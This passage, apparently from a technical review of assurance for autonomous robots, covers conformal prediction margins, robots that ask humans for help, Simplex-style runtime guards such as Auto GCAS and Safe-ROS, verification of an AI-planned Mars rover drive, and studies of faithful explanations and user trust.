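Here β limits how strongly a change in the car's plan can alter the pedestrian's path. With this allowance, coverage stayed at the target and the margin settled at about 0.78 in the simulation's units, compared with 0.54 for the fixed margins. In a second simulation, with one quadcopter flying among five others, every method avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other aircraft, which had learned in training to avoid collisions and so reacted little to changes of plan. Low coverage therefore may not lead to frequent accidents, since others may get out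 of the way. But the guarantee requires a valid β and a safe starting margin, and it is hard to see how an operator would establish β for real workers.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) instead simulates how people would respond to each proposed plan, then recomputes the margin. The quality of the margin therefore depends on the simulated people.

### Averages, rare cases and adaptation

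Even when the cases are exchangeable, a margin that covers 95% of them overall can still cover very few of the situations that matter most. Suppose somebody runs in 4% of cases. A margin that misses all of these but covers 99% of the others still covers 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95%, of all cases.

If the robot can recognise running when it makes its prediction, engineers can calibrate a separate margin for it. This *conditional* variant restores the 95% within each group, but each group needs at least 19 examples, and engineers have to identify the groups first. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 95% for every individual situation and keep the margins narrow enough to be useful.

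*Adaptive* conformal prediction addresses changes over time. After every prediction, it updates the α used to calculate the margin:

next α = current α + γ × (0.05 − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers α, which widens the margin, and 19 successes cancel the effect of one miss. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 5% even if the environment changes. But this is only an average over time, and the margin widens only after a miss has happened. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* also argues that the method needs a long warm-up with real people before its guarantee means much.

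Adaptive estimates can still help in practice. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), Yao, Zhang and colleagues gave them to a robot as an extra input while it learned to move through crowds. In conditions like those it trained in, the robot succeeded in 96.93% of runs, with about a quarter as many collisions as earlier methods. It also coped better than they did when people changed speed, behaved differently or walked in groups. The conformal calculation does not guarantee these measured success rates. The team tried the method on a real robot in sparse and dense crowds. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces the usual circles around predicted positions with ellipses, since errors can be larger in one direction than another.

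### Robots that ask for help

When the choice is between separate options, conformal prediction produces a set of options instead of a distance. KnowNo, the system of Ren and colleagues, was an early example for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes four next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. The error in a calibration case is 1 minus the score of the correct option. If the ranked error is 0.7, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.3. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should ask which one.

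A task with several steps breaks exchangeability because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one case and used the lowest score that the correct option received at any step, which is more cautious than using an average. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) notes that averaging over a long task can hide brief uncertainty, which might occur as a robot arm closes its gripper.

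In one hardware experiment, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. It completed 74% of 50 tasks against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the tasks. A mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot can carry out what it chooses, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the person answers truthfully.

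In a test of the planning alone, the language model GPT-3.5 also reached 87%, but it needed help in 86% of cases. Conformal prediction does not improve a weak model, so the person has to answer more questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce this burden through training. They penalise the model when a wrong option would remain in the set beside the right one, and report fewer requests for help than with other training methods.

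*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. A robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, scores these descriptions and "none of the above". If only one movement remains in the conformal set, the arm makes it. If several options remain, the arm asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide it by hand.

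The model's raw scores were badly overconfident, so conformal prediction alone would have produced large sets and too many questions. Yuan and colleagues first had the model list what the user might mean and score the options under each meaning. After the arm also learned from the person's corrections, it put a cup in the intended bin in 85% of 40 trials, matching the target. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 94%. The arm succeeded somewhat less often when it had to insert a block into a hole.

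In the cup task, people had to intervene at a rate of 0.06 per time step with the new method, compared with 0.16 when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the request to intervene. An ensemble may disagree simply because there are several good ways to grasp a cup. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because each question counted as one step of intervention, however long the person took to answer.

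Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on complete tasks. They try many thresholds for when the robot should ask an expert, count the failures at each, and use a statistical test to discard any threshold whose failure rate might exceed the limit. They then choose the remaining threshold at which the robot asks least often. In simulation, with another trained program acting as the expert, three robot models met the target in 11 of 12 settings. The table compares ways of deciding when to ask, for one of the models.

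| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Decisions at which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the camera image is far from stored examples | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the model's scores are spread over many actions | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When a trained predictor expects a large error | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The random case is a useful control because any robot should do better if an expert takes over half its decisions. Choosing the right moments to request help added 6.5 percentage points for the same amount of help. However, the targets were modest, between 35% and 80%. On the longest tasks, this model requested help at 66.3% of decisions and still failed more than half the time. Storing the expert's corrections for later use changes the robot's behaviour, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate the threshold with fresh tasks after every update.

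Rates of asking for help are hard to compare between studies. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the rate as the share of time steps with an intervention and recommends publishing the detector and calibration data with it, since the rate depends heavily on both. Whether a robot should ask also depends on whether the answer is likely to help. A robot in the waste store might be very unsure about a drum that its operator cannot see any better, so asking would only waste time. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained an exploring robot to request help when this was likely to lead to progress. In offline simulation, it explored more than robots that used a fixed threshold and made more progress per request.

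### Outside the envelope, or wrong about it

These measures do not show whether a system is outside its operating envelope (the range of conditions in which it should work) or whether its model misdescribes that envelope. Leahy and colleagues draw this distinction in their paper for the IEEE working group.

Suppose the inspection robot's envelope includes only dry floors, on which its model predicts that it can stop within 20 centimetres. If there is water in aisle 7, the robot is outside its envelope, although the model is still right about dry floors. If its tyres have worn and it now needs 50 centimetres to stop on a dry floor, the envelope's written conditions are all still met, but the model is wrong. Leaving aisle 7 solves the first problem but not the second, because the robot will stop too late in every aisle and may plan its way out using the wrong stopping distance.

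Leahy and colleagues point out that neither out-of-distribution detection nor runtime monitoring is meant to identify a model that no longer reflects the system or its surroundings. In the dry aisle, the camera images look familiar, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs raises no alarm. A monitor could detect that the robot stopped late, and an adaptive margin would widen, but both would respond the same way if the floor were wet. To tell the causes apart, the robot needs separate evidence, such as a moisture sensor reading or a braking test on a patch of floor known to be dry.

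That works only for causes the designers considered. For any other cause, the robot may have evidence that its predictions have become worse, but no evidence of why. Leahy and colleagues want autonomous systems to work out how far such a change weakens their original verification, and to respond, for example by warning users. A robot that cannot identify the change could still give the warning, but it could not determine which of its proofs and margins still hold.

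## Checking each action before and while it is carried out

A robot can avoid actions from which it could not recover even when it cannot identify the cause of its worsening predictions. To do this, it needs a monitor that tests each proposed action and a simple controller that takes over when an action fails the test. If the monitor and controller are small, engineers can verify them thoroughly, even when the planner that proposes the actions is too complex to verify.

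### Guarding a complex program with a simple one

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Sha (2008) explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with an example of two sorting programs. A developer has proved that the slow program sorts correctly but cannot verify the much faster one. She lets the fast program rearrange a list without adding, deleting or changing any item, then checks the order by reading through the result once. If the order is wrong or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

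A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, even though nobody has shown that it is correct.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

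### Whether recovery is still possible

In a robot, each cycle of a Simplex system runs roughly as follows.

1. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to, allowing for delays and errors.
3. The monitor tests whether the fallback controller could keep the robot safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

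The monitor can return control to the advanced controller once the system is "safe and stable" (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025).

Step 3 depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule. It is *recoverable* if the fallback controller can take over from that state and permanently avoid inadmissible ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable because the brakes can no longer prevent a crash. A monitor that intervenes only when a state becomes inadmissible therefore acts too late.

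Engineers can sometimes work out a formula for the recoverable states in advance, which makes the test very fast. For complicated systems this is often impractical, or the formula gives a region much smaller than the true one. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it breaks no rule and ends somewhere the system can remain safe indefinitely. A ground robot can end at rest, a fixed-wing aircraft in a holding circle and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulated manoeuvres are more sensitive to errors in the model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe the recoverable region limits how good the switching can be.

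### Where the monitor has to act

For a robot driving towards a rack, the recoverable states follow from its stopping distance. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the braking and e the largest error in the measured distance, the monitor must act at

distance = v·t + v²/(2a) + e

At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 0.5 m/s², the inspection robot travels 0.2 metres before the brakes act and 1.0 metre while braking, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop. If its laser scanner can be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, the monitor must act when the scanner shows 1.5 metres. The true distance is then between 1.2 and 1.8 metres, so the robot stops anywhere from just short of the rack to 0.6 metres away. The delay has to include the time between checks.

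Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the same robot at 2 m/s would need the monitor to act at 4.7 metres. A fixed limit of 1.5 metres would also be too restrictive at low speed, because the robot could never photograph a drum from half a metre away. A monitor that recalculates the limit from the current speed would let the robot get that close if it had slowed to about 0.35 m/s.

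### Reporting, blocking and adjusting

In basic *runtime verification*, software translates a property into an automaton, a small state machine that follows the states of the running program and reports when the property is violated but does not prevent the violation. The 2021 white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* suggests extending this monitoring to *runtime enforcement*, in which the checking program also prevents the violation.

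A *shield* blocks unsafe actions, often while a program is still learning by trial and error. In the store, a shield could remove "enter aisle 7" from the available actions while the measured dose rate is above the limit. The learned planner would then choose among the remaining actions.

A filter based on a *control barrier function* adjusts an action instead of replacing it. The barrier function h is a number that is positive or zero when the system is safe. The filter lets h fall only slowly, and more slowly the closer it is to zero. For the inspection robot, h could be the measured distance to the rack minus 0.5 metres, which covers the 0.3 metres of range error and the 0.2 metres travelled during the delay. Suppose the rule is

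rate of change of h ≥ −0.5h

When the robot drives towards the rack at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the rule requires v ≤ 0.5h. The robot may drive at up to 1 m/s at 2.5 metres, 0.5 m/s at 1.5 metres and 0.1 m/s at 0.7 metres. If the planner commands 1 m/s at 1.5 metres, the filter outputs 0.5 m/s, the closest allowed speed. Slowing from 1 m/s along this limit never requires braking harder than 0.5 m/s².

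The Simplex monitor would have let the robot continue at full speed until 1.5 metres and then applied the brakes. The barrier filter intervenes a metre earlier but more gently. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a system that switches can *chatter*, alternating rapidly between its two controllers near the limit, which may wear out motors and jolt passengers. Designers can reduce chatter with a *latched* switch, which leaves the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. A barrier filter avoids chatter without a latch, but it needs a mathematical model of how each action changes h and usually takes more computation.

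### A guard for a nuclear inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* describes a guard for an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled commercial robot, on an inspection task. Standard navigation software drives the robot. A BDI agent with a single plan sends a stop signal when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A third program, the orchestrator, normally passes the navigation software's speed commands to the motors, but replaces them with zero when it receives the stop signal.

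The developers used AJPF to verify this property of the agent:

□(**B** too_close → ◇ **B** stopped)

The property means that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. This is weaker than the original requirement that the robot stop immediately. The developers acknowledge that the property allows any delay, because AJPF cannot express deadlines. The agent's plan also adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the signal, so the property could hold even if the motors did not respond.

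A second proof, covering the orchestrator, shows that only zero-speed commands reach the motors while a stop request is in force. The developers proved this for a model written in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, but the robot runs a Python program. They describe the Python program as resuming driving when the stop signals cease, whereas the model keeps the robot stopped until a message cancels the request.

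The developers tested the system in a simulated waste store, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The navigation software often brought it too close to walls and objects. Even after the developers adjusted the software's settings, the guard still had to intervene several times. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, some while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time, though the paper does not give the number of trials.

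The tests support the basic design, but the 5-centimetre limit suits only a slow robot or one with strong brakes. With the delay and braking assumed in the example above, a robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving slower than about 0.14 m/s, even with a perfect scanner.

### Fighter pilots and learned flight controllers

The guard with the most impressive service record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects military aircraft flown by human pilots. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began immediately. If that path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the F-16 level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than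 3,000 feet above the ground.

Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 103 test flights of Auto GCAS with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016. A sponsored Defense One article, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), credits it with saving ten pilots in nine F-16s. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground, so the potential benefit is large.

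If the 1,670 recoveries were independent trials, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 0 to about 0.2%. But the counts of recoveries and saves don't measure how often the system missed a danger and never began a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, which presumably accounts for other kinds of failure too.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than most robots, because the ground does not move and one manoeuvre is enough for the F-16. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so it doesn't have to recognise the ground in camera images. A similar system on a city street would have to detect people and predict where they will go.

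The evidence for learned flight controllers is more theoretical. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to control groups of simulated F-16s. Neither the advanced controller nor the fallback controller has to be verified beforehand. The monitor always holds a sequence of fallback commands that it has already checked. When the advanced controller proposes a command, the fallback controller proposes a new sequence to follow it, and the monitor checks the two together. If they pass, the aircraft carries out the command and the new sequence replaces the stored one. If they fail, or the check takes too long, the aircraft follows the stored sequence.

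Mehmood and colleagues prove that this prevents collisions even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. The result is valuable because it does not require reliable networks, but it relies on a model of the aircraft, and a simulation cannot show how closely real F-16s would match that model.

### Checking a generated route before sending it to Mars

A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so engineers have to check a route before the rover starts driving. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Claude, a vision-language model made by Anthropic. The model analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, then chose the waypoints.

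JPL, which operates the rover, reports in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

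Human drivers also reviewed the plans and made small changes. Ground-level images, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there. Neither account states whether the simulation had flagged this stretch. A simulation can predict a hazard only if its terrain data include it, so the human review provided a partly independent check.

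The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that it still chose its own path between waypoints. Two successful drives are weak evidence that the simulation is reliable, especially since the human drivers and the rover's own navigation could both have corrected errors in the plan.

### Fisher's objection to relying on monitors

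Fisher considers it "far too popular" to let an autonomous system act freely and rely on runtime verification to flag bad behaviour. His slides give little of his reasoning, but part of it is probably that a flag may come too late to prevent harm and does not show why the planner chose the bad action.

A monitor also cannot choose the response. Leahy and colleagues give the example of weakening brakes and add that identifying and verifying the right fallback is difficult. Suppose wear has halved the inspection robot's braking to 0.25 m/s². If the monitor still triggers braking 1.5 metres from the rack, the robot could hit the rack at about 0.7 m/s. Once the monitor has detected the weak brakes, the robot could begin braking at 2.5 metres, limit its speed to 0.7 m/s or abandon the mission. The monitor's distance rule cannot determine which is best, because that depends on how important the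 remaining work is and whether the brakes are likely to get worse.

Simplex partly addresses both objections, because the monitor acts while recovery is still possible and engineers have chosen and verified the response beforehand. But the response can be relied on only if its assumptions hold, which here include braking at 0.5 m/s².

Defenders of guards reply that the guard may be the only part anyone can fully verify. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a guard does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't verify it again whenever the main controller changes. This matters most when the main controller is a neural network too large to verify.

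The reply is a good argument for building a guard, but not for neglecting the planner. Hobbs and colleagues themselves state that a guard is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, requires the same rigorous standard for the high-performance part. One reason is that guards sometimes fail. If a guard fails once in every 1,000 times the robot needs it, there will be a failure about every 100 days with a planner that needs it ten times a day, and about every 83 years with one that needs it once a month.

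### Shared sensors and late alarms

The *Safe-ROS* guard and the navigation software use the same laser scanner and the same computer. If the scanner fails to detect a dark drum, the navigation software may steer the robot towards it and the guard will not intervene. The developers describe this as a compromise for the prototype and want the two systems to be independent in a final version. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* reports that Canadian nuclear regulation requires a power plant's safety and control systems to be completely separate. Using separate sensors is not enough if both fail in the same circumstances. Another scanner of the same type might also miss the drum, whereas a bumper switch would detect it, but only on contact.

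The guard can also fail along with the software it runs on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the fallback controller, the guarantee no longer holds. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the guard and that the guard always runs on time. One of his group's projects puts the simple controller in a configurable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it.

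The monitor must run on time because even a short delay uses up the safety margin. If a busy computer increases the inspection robot's delay from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the monitor needs to act 1.8 metres from the rack. If it still acts at 1.5 metres, the robot could hit the rack at about 0.55 m/s.

Sometimes no monitor can act early enough. If a worker steps out from behind a rack half a metre ahead, a robot travelling at 1 m/s cannot stop in time. The guard has to limit the robot's speed to about 0.6 m/s before it reaches any gap where someone might appear, and even that is slow enough only if the worker then stands still. Setting the limit therefore requires somebody to work out in advance where people might be.

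### Needless interventions and unsafe stops

Engineers can make alarms earlier by widening the margins, but the guard will then intervene more often when there is no danger. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers do not count a recovery as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

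The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm causes only a short delay. A needless stop does little harm when the inspection robot is in a cool aisle, but in a hot one somebody may have to walk in and fetch it.

A correct alarm can also trigger the wrong response. *Safe-ROS* acknowledges that stopping does not guarantee safety if the robot stops near a hazard. Auto GCAS must not begin its automatic recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for instance, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. These restrictions prevent some accidents but leave the pilot without protection while they apply.

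A guard that can only stop the inspection robot may leave it in a high-radiation aisle. A guard that can also reverse the robot must check whether the aisle behind it is clear, and one that can choose between stopping and reversing must weigh the dose rate against the risk of hitting somebody. Each addition makes the guard harder to verify, and eventually it becomes a decision component that needs the same scrutiny as any other. Engineers could extend the single-plan agent in *Safe-ROS* in this way by adding plans and checking the result with AJPF, as long as they keep the number of beliefs small.

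## Explaining a decision to the people it affects

Suppose the inspection robot stops in aisle 7 and the store manager reads on its screen, "I stopped because the dose rate was too high". The robot's software may have looked up the belief that triggered the stop, so that the explanation comes from the mechanism that made the decision. Alternatively, a separate program, such as a language model, may have written a likely reason afterwards from the sensor records. The manager would see the same sentence either way, but the separate program could be wrong, for example if the robot had actually stopped for an obstacle.

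An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the causes that produced the decision, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain*, an essay on self-driving cars, treats faithfulness as a requirement for all explainable AI. The manager can judge plausibility by reading the screen, but testing faithfulness takes an experiment. Engineers can replay the decision with only the dose reading lowered. If the robot drives on, the dose mattered. If it still stops, either the explanation is wrong or a second cause was enough to stop it. They can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the lighting. If that changes the decision, the explanation was incomplete.

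### A robot that answers questions

Luckcuck and colleagues' abstract architecture for explainable autonomy pairs the BDI agent with a second program, the Explainer. Together they form a "Central Executive", which receives all the information in the system. Other components may exchange messages directly only if the Central Executive gets a copy. The Explainer stores raw sensor data, the beliefs derived from them, and the plan that each event triggered.

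Suppose the rover sets out for waypoint B but diverts to waypoint C, and its operator asks why. The Explainer can answer that the sensors indicate an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could also show a picture of the supposed obstacle, since the rover's belief may be false even if the explanation reports it faithfully.

The Explainer should also answer questions about things the rover has not done. An inspector might ask why it can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The Explainer gives the agent the instruction as a dry run, the agent looks for a plan it is allowed to carry out, and the Explainer reports which rule or belief blocked the instruction. The inspector does not need to know any logic. But each dry run tests one instruction under one set of beliefs, so it does not replace model checking. Dry runs also require changes to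 the agent's reasoning cycle, and Luckcuck and colleagues left implementing the architecture to future work.

### Your own card or a colleague's

Software still has to select which stored facts belong in an answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes an algorithm that selects them from a *goal-plan tree*. The top of the tree is a goal, the branches are ways of achieving it or steps towards it, and the tips are actions. Conditions on the branches determine when each option is available.

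In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. The kitchen has poor but free coffee and requires a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has decent free coffee in her office, but it is available only when she is there. The shop sells good, expensive coffee. Ann is out, and the agent has money and can use either its own staff card or a colleague's. It takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

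Someone then asks, "Why did you take your own card?" The algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree. It collects the goals that the action served, the conditions that made it possible, and the conditions that ruled out other options. If the agent did not take an available option, the algorithm adds a preference, which Winikoff calls a "valuing". This produces six factors.

A *contrastive* question includes an alternative, as in "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?" The algorithm drops whatever applies equally to both cards. Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so Ann's absence and the price of shop coffee cannot explain the choice between them, and two factors remain.

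| Factor | Type | In the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | desire | no |
| I had my own card | belief | yes |
| A staff card was available | belief | no |
| Ann was not in her office | belief | no |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | preference | yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | preference | no |

People often don't state the alternative. When they don't, the algorithm can consider every action the agent could have taken instead, and keep each factor that helps explain why the agent chose its action over at least one of them. In the coffee example, this brings back all six factors, because going to the shop was one of the alternatives.

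Winikoff also generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes each. Once full explanations grew beyond ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly the same. So an operator of a large system could still get a short answer, provided she says what she expected.

The preferences are the weakest part of the explanation. The algorithm infers them from the choice itself, so a person told "I preferred my own card" learns little more than that the agent took it. Winikoff points out that developers can make such answers more precise by recording in the tree how each option affects what the agent values, such as cost or quality.

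### What 104 people made of the answers

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each participant read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Participants rated their trust in each system and said whether it had done what it should. Those who received explanations also rated the quality and level of detail of the explanations, and how well they understood the system.

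Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the pancake robot (p = 0.009), and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). Winikoff gives no standardised effect sizes, but half a point on a five-point scale is noticeable. In two of the six scenarios, people who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had acted correctly. Ratings of quality and detail did not differ significantly. Perceived understanding differed in only one scenario (p = 0.041), and six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 26% of the time.

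Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust was higher with no explanation than with a full one, though not significantly. (The paper swaps the two systems' medians for full explanations between comparisons, but both are lower than the medians for no explanation either way.) In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

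When participants saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation was that it did so "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". This is accurate, but it omits the low battery, so it doesn't explain why the drone stopped helping the rescuer, which is probably what most readers would have wondered.

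The participants read short texts about systems they would never have to operate. The system also made a sensible decision in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate. The study therefore cannot show whether either kind of explanation would have helped them notice a bad decision.

### Trust, reliance and noticing errors

*Reliance* is what people do with a system's output, and it can differ from the trust they report. Winikoff cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made participants less likely to follow the recommendation of a health-support application for children with diabetes. He also cites work on autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which people given contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but understood the vehicle no better.

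Experiments with other decision aids have tested more directly how people respond to wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with a model's help. People who could see how the model worked were less able to spot and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

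An evaluation can easily miss this effect. Suppose an operator reviews 100 of the inspection robot's decisions, 90 good and 10 bad. Without explanations, she accepts 80 of the good ones and 4 of the bad ones, so she judges 86 correctly. With explanations, she accepts 88 of the good ones and 9 of the bad ones, so she judges 89 correctly. Her trust and overall score have both gone up, but she now catches one bad decision instead of six. In a safety-critical system, that loss could easily outweigh the gain. Researchers therefore need to include bad decisions in their tests and count separately how many of them people catch.

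An accurate explanation can also be unwelcome. If a car announces that it is braking for a cyclist but the passenger sees only a road sign, she learns that its perception has failed. This can worry her, and unlike a safety driver, she has no controls with which to take over.

### When to explain

According to *Efficiently Explained*, occupants of autonomous vehicles generally prefer to hear the reason for an action before it happens, and probably need fewer explanations as they get used to the vehicle. Every explanation adds to their mental workload, even if it tells them nothing new. Leaving one out can also add to the workload, presumably because they have to work out for themselves why the vehicle acted as it did.

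*Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bairy, 2025) develops an algorithm that uses a model of attention to choose when to give an explanation. The model predicts where a person will look based on how noticeable something is, how much effort it takes to look at it, how likely it is to offer new information and how valuable that information would be. Such an algorithm might skip the explanation for a routine stop at a red light but give one before an unexpected stop in the middle of a road.

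Operators have a similar problem with less room for error. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail could delay an operator's decision at a critical moment, and suggest shorter answers in an emergency. If the inspection robot stalls in a hot aisle, "left motor failed, dose rate 12" is probably enough until somebody decides whether to go in, and the rest can follow once the robot is out.

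### Explaining a network, or replacing it

The rust detector has no goal-plan tree to search, so engineers need another way to explain its answers. A *saliency map* colours each part of a photograph by how strongly that part affects the network's score. One method of making the map covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how far the score for rust falls.

A saliency map shows where the network found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. If the map highlights the lower rim of a drum, the network may have detected rust, or a label that happened to be on most of the rusty drums in its training data. Some maps do not even show where the evidence was. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reports that several methods still produced similar maps after networks' trained weights were replaced with random numbers, so these maps revealed little about what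 the networks had learned.

A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that engineers train to imitate the network's outputs. Engineers can read the tree, but it explains the network only where the two agree. For example, if the rust detector reports rust on 5% of drums, a surrogate that always outputs "no rust" agrees with it 95% of the time but explains none of its reports of rust.

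In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a model is wrong in some cases unless it matches the model so completely that it could replace it. Users may not know which cases those are. Rudin also disputes the common belief that accurate models have to be opaque. When the data consist of a few meaningful quantities, she argues, careful work often produces a simple model that performs about as well. Developers should then use that model, because it needs no separate explanation.

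One reply is that imperfect explanations can still be useful. If a saliency map keeps highlighting labels, engineers have good reason to check the training data, even if the map misses other causes. This supports using maps to find faults, but not showing them to a store manager as the reason for a decision. Another reply is that even a model with a simple form can be hard to understand, since few people could follow a decision tree with 1,000 branches.

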